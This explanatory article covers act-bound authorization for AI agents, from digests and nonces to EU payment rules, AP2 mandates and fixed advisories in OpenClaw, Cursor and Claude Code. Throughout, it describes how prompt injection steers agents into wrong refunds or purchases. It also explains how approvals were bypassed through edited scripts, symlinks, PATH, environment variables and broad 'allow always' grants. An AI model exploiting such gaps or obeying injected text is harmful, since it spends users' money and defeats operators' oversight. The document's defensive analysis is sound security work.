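# Act-Bound Authorization for AI Agents: Tying Permission to One Exact Tool Call

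## What it means to authorize one action by an AI agent

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that carries out tasks by operating other software, such as looking up records, sending email, editing files or moving money. The model only produces text, but some of that text is a tool call, a structured request that names an operation and gives its arguments. The software around the model, usually called the runtime, can then execute the request. Act-bound authorization controls this step by recording the exact proposed call, deciding whether to allow it, issuing permission for that call only, and checking at execution that the call about to run is the permitted one.

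Most controls on agents are coarser than authorization of a single action. They determine which tools an agent can use, or whose account it acts for, and allow any call within those limits. That was tolerable when programmers decided in advance what a program would do. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that conventional distributed systems fix the sequence of calls in their code, whereas an agent assembles its sequence at run time, from a context that mixes instructions with whatever it has read.

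### From text to effect

*Tool Selection Is Not Execution* (Das, 2026), an individual's draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (the body that standardizes internet protocols), traces how an input leads to an action in a typical runtime. A user's message or a retrieved document enters the model's context, the model emits a tool call, and the runtime dispatches the call, which produces an effect (a change in the world or in stored data). Tricking an agent therefore results in an operation, whereas tricking a chat model only results in bad text, which a reader can ignore.

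Between the model's output and the dispatch, a tool call is only a proposed action that nobody has given permission to run. Many runtimes have no such stage and execute whatever call the model selects, provided the tool is available.

Outsiders can influence that selection. Agents read material that neither the user nor the developer wrote, such as emails, web pages and the results of earlier tool calls. *AutoPI* (2026), a paper on automated attack testing, defines prompt injection as hiding instructions in that material. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), attributes the weakness to the models, which have no built-in separation between instructions and data. Developers can train a model to prioritize its real instructions, or they can mark certain passages as data, but both measures add a distinction that the underlying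 technology lacks. According to Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection*, the agency's researchers wrote that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated in the way that SQL injection, an older attack on databases, can be.

Models have improved since then, and by mid-2025 simple, fixed attacks were no longer a useful test. But *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, Google DeepMind, November 2026) showed that a more capable automated attacker could still reliably get models, even ones that had looked robust on public benchmarks, to follow instructions planted in tool output.

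A call can also go wrong without an attacker. A model can misplace a decimal point, confuse two customers with the same surname, or carry an amount over from an earlier ticket. Whether the cause is an injected instruction or a model error, the runtime receives a well-formed call, and nothing in the call's format distinguishes the two.

### The wrong refund

Suppose a shop uses an agent to handle support tickets. The agent can read tickets, search the shop's help pages and issue refunds. Customer A received a damaged item, and a supervisor has agreed to refund her 12.00. The agent then proposes a refund of 1,200.00, or a refund of 12.00 to someone else's account. (The amounts come from Das, who requires that permission for the smaller refund not authorize the larger.) The shop may well have several controls, and each can work as designed while the wrong refund goes through.

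A tool allowlist lists the operations an agent may use. It includes the refund tool because the agent needs it to pay the 12.00 refund.

The schema check tests the form of the call. The amount must be a number, and the payee must be a valid account identifier. The amount 1,200.00 passes because it is a number. A developer could add a ceiling of, say, 500.00, which would stop this call. The check would still pass a payment of 120.00 to any valid account, because a ceiling can't determine which customer the shop owes.

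OAuth, a widely used standard that gives one program limited access to another service, adds a credential. This is usually a bearer token, which Jones and Hardt (2012) define in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* as a token that anyone who has it can use in any way that any other holder can. The token is limited by a scope, typically a short label for a kind of access, so a scope that covers issuing refunds covers all refunds. In May 2023, Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell wrote in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* that a scope is not sufficient to express a request such as "transfer an amount of 45 Euros to Merchant A". Their extension lets a program ask for permission with a structured object that gives the currency, the amount, and the creditor's name and account. OAuth can therefore carry these details, but an ordinary scoped token leaves them out.

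A sandbox limits the damage a compromised agent can do by confining its processes to certain files and network connections. But the shop deliberately allows the agent to call the refund tool from inside the sandbox, so the sandbox doesn't block incorrect refunds.

The session-wide "yes" came at the start of the day, when an employee clicked a button allowing the agent to use its refund tool. That click is a standing grant, which means it permits a range of future actions. The range includes refunding 1,200.00 to Customer A, even though the employee never saw an amount.

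The shop might also run a filter, often another model, that looks for suspicious calls and could catch this one. But such filters are probabilistic, and Das argues for a further gate that does not depend on a model's judgment.

Limits can also be lost after they are recorded correctly. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user permits an agent to send one particular summary to Alice, and the system's policy records both the content and the recipient. But the credential the system issues grants a general permission to send mail. The mail service validates that credential correctly and would deliver mail to Bob just as readily. The 12.00 is lost in the same way if the shop's policy includes the amount but the token it issues does not.

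This kind of failure is called a confused deputy, after Hardy's October 1988 paper. *The Confused Deputy* describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. A compiler there had a license to write files in its own directory so that it could store usage statistics. It also let users name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had the license, and the billing information was lost. The code that wrote the output was correct until someone added the license. Hardy attributed the failure to the compiler having two sources of authority, its own license and the user's request, and no way to indicate which it was using for a given write.

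The support agent is in much the same position because it has the shop's authority to pay refunds and works from text that customers write. The NCSC draws the same parallel and recommends viewing prompt injection as the exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy".

Hardy proposed capabilities as the remedy. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* had defined a capability as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may access the object named in it. A Tymshare user would have given the compiler a ticket for the output file instead of the file's name, and the compiler would have used that ticket to write the file. Because the same ticket identifies the file and authorizes the write, the compiler cannot take the choice of file from one party and the permission to write from another.

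Capabilities and bearer tokens both grant authority to whoever holds them, but the holder of a bearer token names the target separately, in the arguments of each request. A refund of 12.00 can become 1,200.00 in those arguments. Switching to capabilities would help the shop only if each capability covered a single refund, with the amount and payee already in it, rather than the refund tool as a whole. Act-bound authority is roughly this kind of permission, valid only for the action whose record it names.

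### Record, validate, bind, check

Getting from a proposed refund to a paid one takes four steps.

Software turns the tool call into an action record, a fixed and structured description of what would happen. For the refund, this would include the operation, amount, currency, payee account and ticket number. The risk at this stage is an ambiguous record. "Refund Customer A" could mean a refund of 12.00 or 1,200.00. Even a record with an amount can be ambiguous if one component reads "1,200" as 1200 and another reads it as 1.2, treating the comma as a decimal point. Canonicalization deals with such differences by rewriting equivalent calls into one standard form.

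Software can then compute a hash of the record. A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length (256 bits for SHA-256, a common choice). The same input always gives the same value, and with a sound function nobody has a practical way of finding two inputs that share one. Computer systems used a related idea for passwords long before agents existed. Saltzer and Schroeder describe systems that stored only a transformed version of each password, using a transformation that was hard to invert, and applied the same transformation to whatever the user typed before comparing the two. For an action *a*, with canonicalization *C* and hash function *H*, the action digest is

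d = H(C(a)).

Changing the amount or the payee in the record changes the digest. The digest protects only the fields in the record, so if the record omits the payee, the digest is the same for every payee.

To validate a proposed action, rules, a person or a model decide whether it should be permitted. For a refund, a rule might compare the amount with the price of the order and the payee with the account that paid for it. If the order cost 12.00, that rule rejects a refund of 1,200.00, whatever text led the agent to propose it. Validation can also use provenance, the record of which sources influenced the call. Under Das's draft, a financial action that originates in retrieved text is reviewed more strictly or refused, without the software having to detect an injection in the text.

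**Binding authority to the action.** After approval, an issuer creates permission that names the action digest, and normally signs it so that the agent cannot forge or edit it. This step guards against substitution (using permission for one call to run another) and replay (using it again for the same call). The digest prevents substitution but not replay, because a second refund of 12.00 to the same customer for the same ticket can produce an identical record.

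To prevent replay, the issuer puts a fresh nonce, a value meant to be used once, into each permission, and the component that pays refunds keeps a list of the nonces it has already accepted. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a paper version, in which users carried a list of passwords that were each good for one login and crossed them off as they went. Each approval then leads to at most one execution, provided the system marks the nonce as used in a way that prevents two simultaneous requests from both being accepted. Jones and Hardt list another misuse, token redirect, in which someone presents a token to a server other than the one it was meant for. An issuer can prevent this by also naming the component that may accept the permission.

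**Check it at execution.** The enforcement point is the component that carries out the action and can refuse to. Just before paying, it takes the call it has actually received, *a′*, and tests whether

H(C(a′)) = d.

It also verifies that the permission is genuine, unexpired and unused. If any test fails, no refund goes out. The aim is to prevent the refund from being changed after it has been authorized.

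Bishop and Dilger's *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses* (1996) gives the general form of this problem, which two research projects had already described in the 1970s. In a time-of-check-to-time-of-use flaw, a program checks some characteristic of an object and then acts as if it still held, when it no longer does. An attacker can exploit the flaw only by changing something relevant in the interval between the check and the action. An agent that waits for a supervisor's approval can create an interval of hours.

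Comparing digests catches changes to the call itself but not to what the call refers to. Bishop and Dilger describe a similar distinction in the Unix operating system. Unix looks up a file's path name afresh at each use, so the same name can lead to different files at different times, whereas a file descriptor points directly to one file. A refund record that gives the payee as "Customer A's default account" behaves like a path name, because the account may change while the record's text and digest stay the same. Recording the account number removes that problem. The enforcement point must also look up facts outside the call when the call is made, such as whether the supervisor has since withdrawn the approval.

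### A check that nothing bypasses

None of this helps if the agent has another way to pay. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, set out the idea of a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs against a list of what that program's user may do. The monitor had to be tamper-proof, the system had to invoke it every time, and it had to be small enough to analyze and test completely.

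Anderson applied these demanding conditions to GCOS III, a Honeywell operating system of the time. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but suspended this check whenever the system's supervisor program ran on a user's behalf, so the check was not always invoked. The supervisor could not serve as the monitor either, because with its supporting software it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many to test exhaustively. A language model exceeds the size limit by far more, which is a good reason to leave the final comparison to a small amount of ordinary code, even where a model takes part in validation.

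Saltzer and Schroeder made constant invocation a design principle, which they called complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They added that designers should be skeptical of proposals to save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. An approval that covers a whole session is this kind of remembered result.

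For the shop, complete mediation means that every route to a refund passes through the enforcement point. If the agent can also open a command line and contact the payment provider directly with a stored key, it can bypass even a perfect check inside the refund tool. Das's definition of the enforcement point therefore excludes any component that the agent can skip. Complete mediation is probably the hardest of the conditions to establish in practice, because it depends on everything else the agent can reach.

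### The right call and the permitted call

Binding shows that the action that ran is the one somebody permitted, but not that they were right to permit it. Suppose the injected text in a ticket convinces the supervisor as well as the agent, and the supervisor approves 1,200.00. The issuer binds permission to that amount, the digests match, and the nonce is fresh, so every check passes and the shop still loses the money.

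Zhou and Zhang treat these as separate obligations, one to express correctly what the user authorizes and one to preserve it during execution, and they write the latter as a formula. Let P be the approved policy and M(P) the credentials and rules that implement it. E(M(P)) is then the set of effects those controls allow, and α translates these effects into the policy's vocabulary. The condition is

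α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧,

which means that everything the controls allow must lie within what the policy permits. Under act-bound authorization, the right-hand side shrinks to a single refund of 12.00 to Customer A, and a credential that could also pay 1,200.00 breaks the condition. But the formula takes P as given. If P wrongly permits 1,200.00, paying it satisfies the condition.

*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026), which proposes a mandatory checkpoint between an agent and its tools, limits its guarantees to the point of execution and leaves the correctness of intent out of scope. This is a reasonable division of labor, since deciding whether a customer deserves a refund takes judgment that a mechanical comparison of two digests cannot provide.

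The division is less clear when an argument of the call is itself a program. A supervisor can read "refund 12.00 to this account" and know what will happen. If the agent proposes to run a 200-line script, the digest fixes every character of the script, but the script's effect can also depend on files on the machine that may have changed since the approval. The supervisor has approved an exact text and may have only a rough idea of what it will do. Das lists arguments of this sort as a residual risk.

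## Payment approvals tied to an amount and a payee

A payment is easier to approve exactly than a script, because the payer can see most of what will happen from the amount and the payee. EU law already requires banks and other payment companies to tie an approval to both. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets standards for strong customer authentication, in which a payer proves their identity in at least two ways, such as with a password and a phone. This generates an authentication code, which the payment company checks before it acts.

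Article 5 of the regulation adds a requirement called dynamic linking for remote payments. The company must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee. It must generate a code specific to the amount and payee the payer agreed to, and accept the code only for that amount and payee. Changing either one must invalidate the code. If a payer approves 12.00 to one account and malware then changes the order to 1,200.00, the code no longer works and the payment should fail.

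The company must also protect the information on the payer's screen, or the payer could see 12.00 while approving 1,200.00. Under Article 4, it may accept each code only once. The regulation requires these results and lets companies choose the cryptography, but the institution that moves the money has the duty to refuse.

When a payer approves a batch of payments, the authentication code must be specific to the batch's total and its payees. As written, that rule doesn't require the code to fix each payee's share. If a batch pays 400.00 to one supplier and 100.00 to another, swapping the two amounts leaves the total and the payees unchanged. Like an action digest, an authentication code protects only the fields used to compute it.

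The regulation also lets people spend without a fresh approval, within limits. A company may skip strong authentication for the later payments in a series that sends the same amount to the same payee, and for payments of any amount to a payee on a list the payer has set up. It may also skip authentication for remote payments of up to 30 euros, as long as the payer's earlier such payments since the last strong authentication either total no more than 100 euros or number no more than five. These exemptions are bounded standing grants, and the low-value one works only if the payment company keeps a running total or count of those earlier payments.

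Berryman (2026) reported in *Two EU sites, two clocks* that the Council of the EU adopted its positions on a Payment Services Regulation and a third Payment Services Directive on 29 October 2026, by 27 votes to 0. The European Parliament still had to vote on the texts at second reading before they could be signed and published. Neither was law in early November, so the 2018 standards still applied.

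### AP2's mandates

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies a similar idea to purchases by AI agents. Google announced the protocol in September 2025, and its *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* says standardization will continue at the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that prompt injection cannot feasibly be prevented, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker.

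AP2's core specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, defines five roles. The shopping agent finds products and assembles the order. The merchant sells them, and its payment processor handles the payment. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet, supplies the means of payment. The trusted surface is a screen where the user reads and approves the terms, and it must not rely on a language model. One company can play several roles, but every role must do its checking in deterministic code.

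Users give permission through signed records called mandates. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a Payment Mandate covers what it may pay. A closed mandate applies to one purchase, while an open mandate sets limits for a purchase the agent hasn't found yet.

| Mandate | What it fixes | Who signs it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed Checkout | One order, as the merchant signed it | The user if present, otherwise the agent | Merchant |
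| Closed Payment | One amount, payee and payment method for that order | The user if present, otherwise the agent | Credential provider, card network, payment processor |
| Open Checkout | Acceptable items, quantities and merchants | The user | Merchant |
| Open Payment | Limits on amounts, payees, payment methods and dates | The user | Credential provider, card network, payment processor |

This table simplifies slightly by saying "the user." After the user approves, the trusted surface signs with a key that belongs either to the user's own credential or to the company that provides the agent. If the key belongs to the company, merchants and wallets have to trust the company to keep it out of the agent's reach.

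AP2's *Payment Mandate* says that a closed mandate must contain the payee, the amount and currency, the payment method, and a transaction identifier. Amounts are whole numbers of the currency's smallest unit, so 199.00 dollars becomes 19900, which avoids ambiguity about commas and decimal points. The transaction identifier is a hash of the order that the merchant signed. The matching Checkout Mandate contains the same hash, so nobody can use permission to pay for one order to pay for another.

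The hash also lets the payment companies refer to an order without seeing what is in it. To stop anyone from working out the contents by hashing likely orders and looking for a match, AP2 requires the merchant to use a signature method that includes fresh randomness. This makes the hash of even a predictable order impossible to guess.

### Buying a pair of shoes

The examples in AP2's documentation describe the purchase of one pair of limited-edition shoes, women's size 9, for $199.00. If the user is present, the purchase goes as follows.

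1. The agent puts the shoes in a basket, and the merchant signs an order that lists the item, the quantity and the total.
2. The agent drafts a Checkout Mandate and a Payment Mandate, each containing the hash of that order, and passes them to the trusted surface.
3. The trusted surface displays the terms. The user approves them, for instance with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs both mandates.
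4. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the user's wallet, which verifies it and returns a payment token.
5. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the merchant, which compares the mandate with the current order and starts the payment.
6. The payment processor verifies that the token is for this order. The processor and the merchant then issue signed receipts.

Suppose the merchant raises the price to 209.00 after step 3. The new order has a different hash, so the signed mandates no longer match and the merchant has to reject them. The same happens if the shoe size or return policy changes, because the order contains those too. In this respect AP2 binds more than the EU rules, which cover the amount and the payee but not the goods. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a shopping standard that AP2 works with, has a similar rule. Its *AP2 Mandates* requires the Checkout Mandate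 to contain the full order, including the merchant's authorization, so the mandate's signature also covers the merchant's signature.

To let the agent buy the shoes later on its own, the user approves two open mandates. In AP2's example, they permit a payment of up to $200 to one named merchant, for one pair of the shoes, within an hour. They also contain the agent's public key, so only this agent can use them.

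When the agent finds the shoes at 199.00, it signs closed mandates for that exact order with its own key. Each one includes a hash that ties it to the open mandate, a fresh nonce, and the name of its intended recipient. The agent then presents the open and closed mandates together. The wallet and the merchant each verify the chain of signatures, confirm that the closed mandate keeps every value fixed in the open one, and check it against each limit. A limit of a type they don't recognize counts as a failure, but either of them can then ask for the user to come back and approve the exact order.

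These mandates allow any price from zero to 200.00, but reject a price of 201.00, a different merchant or a different shoe. The user has therefore approved a set of possible purchases rather than one. The wallet still receives permission for a single exact payment, but the agent chose that payment and it was approved under a rule.

The user can leave more open than the price. An open Checkout Mandate might require one pair of shoes from a list of two styles, red and blue, plus one pair of socks. Either style with socks would satisfy it, but both pairs of shoes would not. Checking this gets complicated when a product appears on several lists, because a single item must not count twice. AP2 suggests treating the check as a maximum-flow problem, a standard calculation in which each item in the basket can count toward only one requirement. If a mandate includes no limit of a given type, such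 as a list of allowed payees, the constraint check does not restrict that field.

Approving a range of prices probably doesn't satisfy dynamic linking by itself, because the European Commission's rules require a code specific to the amount the payer agreed to. The closest thing to a range in Article 5 is a card hold, where the payer consents to an exact amount for the merchant to reserve and the code covers that amount. When an agent makes a purchase later, a European payment company would need either a new approval at checkout or a legal basis for skipping it, such as an exemption.

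### Spending the limit twice

The open mandates in this example permit one pair of shoes. But if the agent signs closed mandates for two separate orders of 199.00, each one is within the 200.00 limit. Some component has to record the first purchase so that the second can be blocked.

AP2 forbids the shopping agent from presenting an open mandate again unless it has received a receipt rejecting the previous attempt. Wallets, card networks and payment processors "MAY" reject overlapping mandates, but they don't have to. This is a weak point because the protocol relies on the agent to obey the rule while treating it as a potential attacker. AP2's *Implementation Considerations* suggests keeping the agent's signing key behind deterministic code that inspects each closed mandate before signing it. A refusal by the wallet would be a stronger safeguard because it wouldn't depend on how well someone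 built the agent. EU law takes that approach with authentication codes, which the payment company may accept only once.

Repeated purchases need a running total as well. A user can allow, say, monthly payments up to a maximum of twelve, and attach a budget. For a budget B, earlier payments that add up to S, and a new payment a, the check is

S + a ≤ B.

A mandate cannot supply S, because its contents are fixed when someone signs it. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payments* (2026) describes agentic payment execution as stateless, unlike conventional online shopping. Some component outside the mandate must therefore store S and update it after every payment. If two wallets accepted the same open mandate and each stored only its own total, the user could end up spending twice the budget.

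Payment limits can be ambiguous. AP2 defines the maximum of an amount range as a whole number of cents, but an example in the same document gives it as 100.50. A program that followed the definition literally would reject this value or cap the payment at about one dollar. The budget example has a maximum of 1000.00 with no stated unit, although the payments that count toward it are in cents, so one developer could read it as 1,000 dollars and another as 10. The amount in a closed mandate is unambiguous, but the limits that a program compares it with also need one standard form.

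### Testing the reference code

In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) tested version 0.2.0 of AP2's reference code. They defined twelve attacks on approvals and tried them on several existing designs. Their control was a design of their own that shows the approver the exact action. Five of the twelve attacks applied to AP2. They ran the AP2 code's constraint checks on their own machines with placeholder data and read the source of the sample screen that shows a mandate to the user.

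The constraint checks rejected every attempt to get around the binding. Some tools accept several amount-like arguments, so a check that adds them up can produce a misleadingly small total. AP2 avoids this problem by using a single whole-number amount. It compares payees by their identifiers, so a misleading display name did not redirect a payment. When an open mandate had fixed the payee or the currency, the checks rejected any other.

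The display was weaker because the sample screen shows the payee's name but not the identifier that the constraint check compares. The merchant chooses the name, which can be any length or contain invisible characters, so two different payees can look the same to the user. The user might approve a payment to "Demo Merchant" believing it to be a familiar shop, and the software would then pay another business with that name. To fix this, the screen should show something that differs whenever the identifier differs, such as the identifier itself or a name verified against it.

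A similar gap is possible in one of AP2's examples, in which an agent asks the user's wallet for a signature. The agent's request has one object with the text for the confirmation screen, including a merchant name and "USD 150.00", and another with the mandates, which include the payee's identifier and an amount of 15000 cents. The payment follows the mandates, but the user reads only the confirmation text. A trusted surface should therefore build its display from the mandates or confirm that the two objects agree.

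The remaining problem was budget enforcement, because the reference code relies on the calling program for its record of earlier spending. If the developer who integrates AP2 doesn't store the payments and add them up, the code compares each payment with the budget separately. With a budget of 300.00, two payments of 199.00 would both pass, for a total of 398.00. The fix is to have the component that releases the money keep the total itself, and check and update it in one step so that two simultaneous payments can't both spend the same remaining budget.

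Kodathala and colleagues classify both problems as matters for the integrator or the sample code, not as breaks of the signed mandate. That is fair, although developers often copy sample code, and a budget can't limit total spending without a stored total. The results are also narrow, because the researchers tested no live wallet or shop and marked seven of their attacks, including changing an action after its approval, as not applicable to AP2. The tests therefore provide much stronger support for the constraint logic than for the whole route from the user's approval to the bank.

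Constraints also don't ensure that the agent chooses well among the permitted products. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), a red-team study of AP2, notes that prompt injection can bias which product an agent selects. If the user has allowed any of ten headsets under 200.00, an injected instruction can steer the agent to the worst one, and the purchase will still pass every signature and limit check. AP2 acknowledges this threat and relies on the limits to cap the damage.

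### The card networks' tokens

In a card payment, the wallet can share the Payment Mandate with the card network and receive a token for the purchase, which the merchant then submits for payment. AP2 requires the payment processor to verify that this token is limited to the order in question, and suggests putting the closed Payment Mandate inside the token as one way to do so. It does not prescribe the token's fields, so even when the wallet complies with AP2, whether the token binds the same payee, amount and order as the mandate depends on the network's own specification.

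One of AP2's examples uses a credential type in the namespace of EMVCo, the standards body that the major card networks own. The credential reveals the card's last four digits, the network's code and a credential identifier, none of which limits a payment. The user also signs separate mandate data, which contains the amount, the payee and the hash of the order. If a later component forwarded only the card credential, the limits would be lost, much as the named recipient was in Zhou and Zhang's email example. The processor therefore needs to check that the token is genuine and also check it against the mandate.

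### Why payments are the easy case

The tests came out well partly because a payment has a few fields with clear types, the important ones fit on a phone screen, and amounts are ordered. Someone who accepts a payment of 200.00 for a pair of shoes will normally accept 199.00, so a single number can describe a large set of acceptable actions.

The merchant and the wallet can also refuse a payment, and neither has to trust the agent's account of what the user wanted. The merchant can compare the mandate with its own copy of the order, and the wallet can withhold the token. If something still goes wrong, the mandates and receipts serve as evidence in a dispute, and the money can often be returned.

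An email's recipient list resembles a payee, and a system can bind it in the same way. A digest can fix every character of the body, but the approver still has to read the text to know what it reveals, and no number can limit its confidentiality the way an amount limits a payment. The mail server has no independent record of what the user meant to send, and nobody can reliably recall a message once it has arrived.

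Shell commands lack almost all the features that help with payment approvals. The important argument is a program, and the same program text can have different effects each time it runs. Commands also can't be usefully ordered the way payment amounts can, since deleting one file can do more harm than deleting a thousand. The operating system normally checks only whether the user's account has permission, so it won't refuse a command that differs from the one the user approved.

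AP2's mandates can be extended to other kinds of action. Anyone who adds a new type of limit must specify a unique name, a format, and a procedure for deciding whether an action is within the limit. For payments, that procedure mostly compares numbers and identifiers, but for a command it would have to determine what the command will do, which is often hard to know without running it. An approval can still be tied to one exact command, but a limit as simple and useful as "up to 200.00 dollars" is much harder to write for commands.

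## Released products whose approvals did not cover what ran

Some agents already ask a person before they run a command, and their makers have had to fix approvals that covered less than they seemed to. Vendors usually publish an advisory when they fix a security flaw, and *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects seventeen advisories about approvals that did not cover the action an agent could then run. Thirteen concern OpenClaw, an agent that people install on their own machines. Two concern Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and two concern Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

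Santos-Grueiro set the selection rules before reading the advisories. Each advisory, or the matching record in the public CVE catalog of vulnerabilities, had to name a version that fixes the flaw, a permission (an approval, an allowlist entry or an operator's policy), and a lasting effect outside what that permission covered. The rules excluded command-parsing mistakes, forged approvals, approvals that an agent granted itself, and actions that ran with no approval. Santos-Grueiro also left out four ambiguous advisories. An AI agent that applied the same rules to all 21 candidates agreed with Santos-Grueiro on 18, which suggests that another reviewer would have produced a similar but not identical list.

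In twelve of the seventeen cases, the approval never covered what ran, so the problem didn't depend on anything changing after approval. In the other five, the approval covered the action at first, but then a file, setting or policy changed. Vendors labeled four of those five, and none of the twelve, as time-of-check-to-time-of-use flaws. A developer who looks only for race conditions would therefore miss most of these problems.

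The table shows eight of the cases.

| Product and fixed version | What the user approved | What could run instead | What the fix does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor 1.3 | An entry for a tool server | The entry's command after an edit | Asks again when the entry changes |
| OpenClaw 2026.3.8 | A command that runs a script | The same command with a rewritten script | Compares the script with a snapshot from the approval |
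| OpenClaw 2026.2.25 | A command in one working directory | The command in a different directory, reached through a changed link | Refuses a working directory that is a link |
| Cursor 1.3 | A command in an installation window | The command with arguments the window left out | Shows the arguments |
| OpenClaw 2026.2.23 | A command on one machine | The command on another machine | Compares the machine's identifier |
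| OpenClaw 2026.2.26 | A command with certain environment settings | The command with other settings | Compares a hash of the settings |
| Claude Code 2.1.179 | A plugin pinned to one commit | The newest code on a branch with the same name | Compares the downloaded commit with the pinned one |
| Claude Code 2.1.84 | Trust in one folder | Commands that another folder defines | Validates the link between the folders |

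### Changes after the approval

Cursor can use outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to other software. A configuration file lists each tool server and the command that starts it, and the user approves each entry. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025), versions up to 1.2.4 kept trusting an approved entry after its command had changed. The file can be in a shared code repository, so someone else could change what ran on the user's computer. The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025) reported that version 1.3, released in late July 2025, asks for approval again whenever an entry changes.

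OpenClaw's approvals for shell commands included the arguments, but in a command such as `sh ./script.sh`, the argument is only a file name. GitLab's *GHSA-8g75-q649-6pv6* (2026), a copy of OpenClaw's advisory, explains that OpenClaw didn't check whether the file's contents had changed since the approval. The fix takes a snapshot of the script at approval and blocks the command if the file no longer matches.

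OpenClaw's first fix, on 7 March 2026, covered shell scripts and a few interpreters, the programs that run scripts in other languages. The next day, the maintainers found that scripts for Bun and Deno, two JavaScript runners, still had no snapshot, and they released a second fix on 9 March. GitLab's *GHSA-qc36-x95h-7j53* (2026), published on 13 March, then described the same gap for script runners that OpenClaw did not recognize. As long as the protection depends on a list of known runners, scripts for any runner missing from the list are unprotected. Refusing approval for any command whose files the software can't identify would probably be safer, although it would block some harmless commands.

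The working directory, the folder a command runs in, caused a similar problem. In OpenClaw, a gateway matches commands with approvals, and machines called nodes run the commands. GCVE's *GHSA-MWCG-WFQ3-4GJC* (2026) explains that the gateway compared the directory's path as text, while the node looked up where the path led only when it ran the command. If the path was a symbolic link, a file-system entry that points to another location, its destination could change between those two steps. Bishop and Dilger described this weakness of Unix path names in 1996.

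OpenClaw responded by refusing working directories that are symbolic links, but the new check did not cover parent folders that were links. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25117* (2026) records a further fix in version 2026.2.26, which prepares a fixed plan at approval time containing the arguments, directory, agent and session.

When a command begins with a bare program name such as `tr`, the operating system searches a list of folders, called PATH, for a program with that name. OpenClaw did not record which program it had found at approval, so a later change to the search could make the command run a different one, as GitLab's *GHSA-q399-23r3-hfx4* (2026) reports. Version 2026.3.1 fixes this by checking that the name still leads to the approved program.

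In the remaining case, OpenClaw could queue an action for a node and still deliver it after the operator had tightened the policy. Version 2026.3.22 checks the current policy at delivery. Santos-Grueiro notes that the node carries out the action after delivery, so the check doesn't cover the time in between. The same problem occurs in software other than agents. In 2024, a plugin for the build system Jenkins let users rerun a script after someone had revoked its approval.

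### Actions the approval never covered

Several of the other twelve flaws involve arguments. Cursor's installation window showed a command without its arguments, and OpenClaw's approval text could omit some of them. Both products now show the full arguments. OSV's *GHSA-5v6x-rfc3-7qfr* (2026) describes a related OpenClaw flaw on Windows that is not in Santos-Grueiro's collection. Arguments at the end of a command could run without appearing in the approval text or the audit text.

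OpenClaw also used its displayed text to identify the approved command. That text dropped spaces at the edges of individual arguments, but OpenClaw executed the original arguments, according to GitLab's *GHSA-hwpq-rrpf-pgcq* (2026). Two different programs could therefore share one approval text. This is a failure of canonicalization, where C(*a*) = C(*a′*) even though *a* and *a′* are different actions. Hashing the result cannot help, because the difference is already lost. The fix compares the exact arguments. An earlier fix, in version 2026.2.14, addressed a different mismatch, between the command OpenClaw checked against its allowlist and the arguments it executed.

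An approval also has to identify the machine the command will run on. Deleting a temporary folder may be harmless on a test computer but serious on a server that keeps customer data in a folder with the same name. OSV's *GHSA-6x2m-hqfw-hvpj* (2026) reports that OpenClaw could accept an approval meant for one node as permission to run the command on another node under the same operator. The product now stores the node's identifier with the approval and does not run the command on any other node.

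Environment variables, named settings that a program reads when it starts, can change what a command does without changing its text. OSV's *GHSA-hjvp-qhm6-wrh2* (2026) describes how an approved request could run again with different variables. OpenClaw now requires a record of the arguments, working directory, agent and session, along with a hash of the environment, and refuses to run a request if that record is missing. OSV lists the severity as low, and most default single-operator installations did not rely on the affected feature.

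OSV's *GHSA-98ch-45wp-ch47* (2026) explains that that record could still omit some Windows-compatible environment variable names, because the code that built it and the code that ran the command rewrote the names differently. OpenClaw corrected this in version 2026.4.2. The approval and the execution need to use the same canonical form, or a field the record was designed to include can be missing from a particular record.

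**"Allow always."** In four of the twelve cases, a standing grant was broader than the action the user had approved. OSV's *GHSA-6j27-pc5c-m8w8* (2026) involves wrappers, programs that start other programs. When a user chose "allow always" for a command inside a wrapper, OpenClaw could store permission for the wrapper, which could then start a different command. Version 2026.2.22 also stores the inner program.

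Until version 2026.8.1, the stored permission could still omit that program's arguments, so approving one exact command could also approve the same program with other arguments. That release also tied reusable approvals to a working directory, and standing file-transfer permissions to a machine. Kodathala and colleagues later read the code of version 2026.10.3 and found that "allow always" permissions depended on the arguments and the working directory, which is consistent with these fixes.

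Updating the software does not by itself narrow permissions that users granted earlier, because the old records lack the details that the new checks need. According to OpenClaw's *File transfers*, older file-transfer permissions stay inactive until the operator reviews them, while rules that deny access remain in force. The operator can remove each permission, deliberately keep it as a broad rule, or require a new approval. A new approval records the exact machine, the command, the requested path and the location that path leads to.

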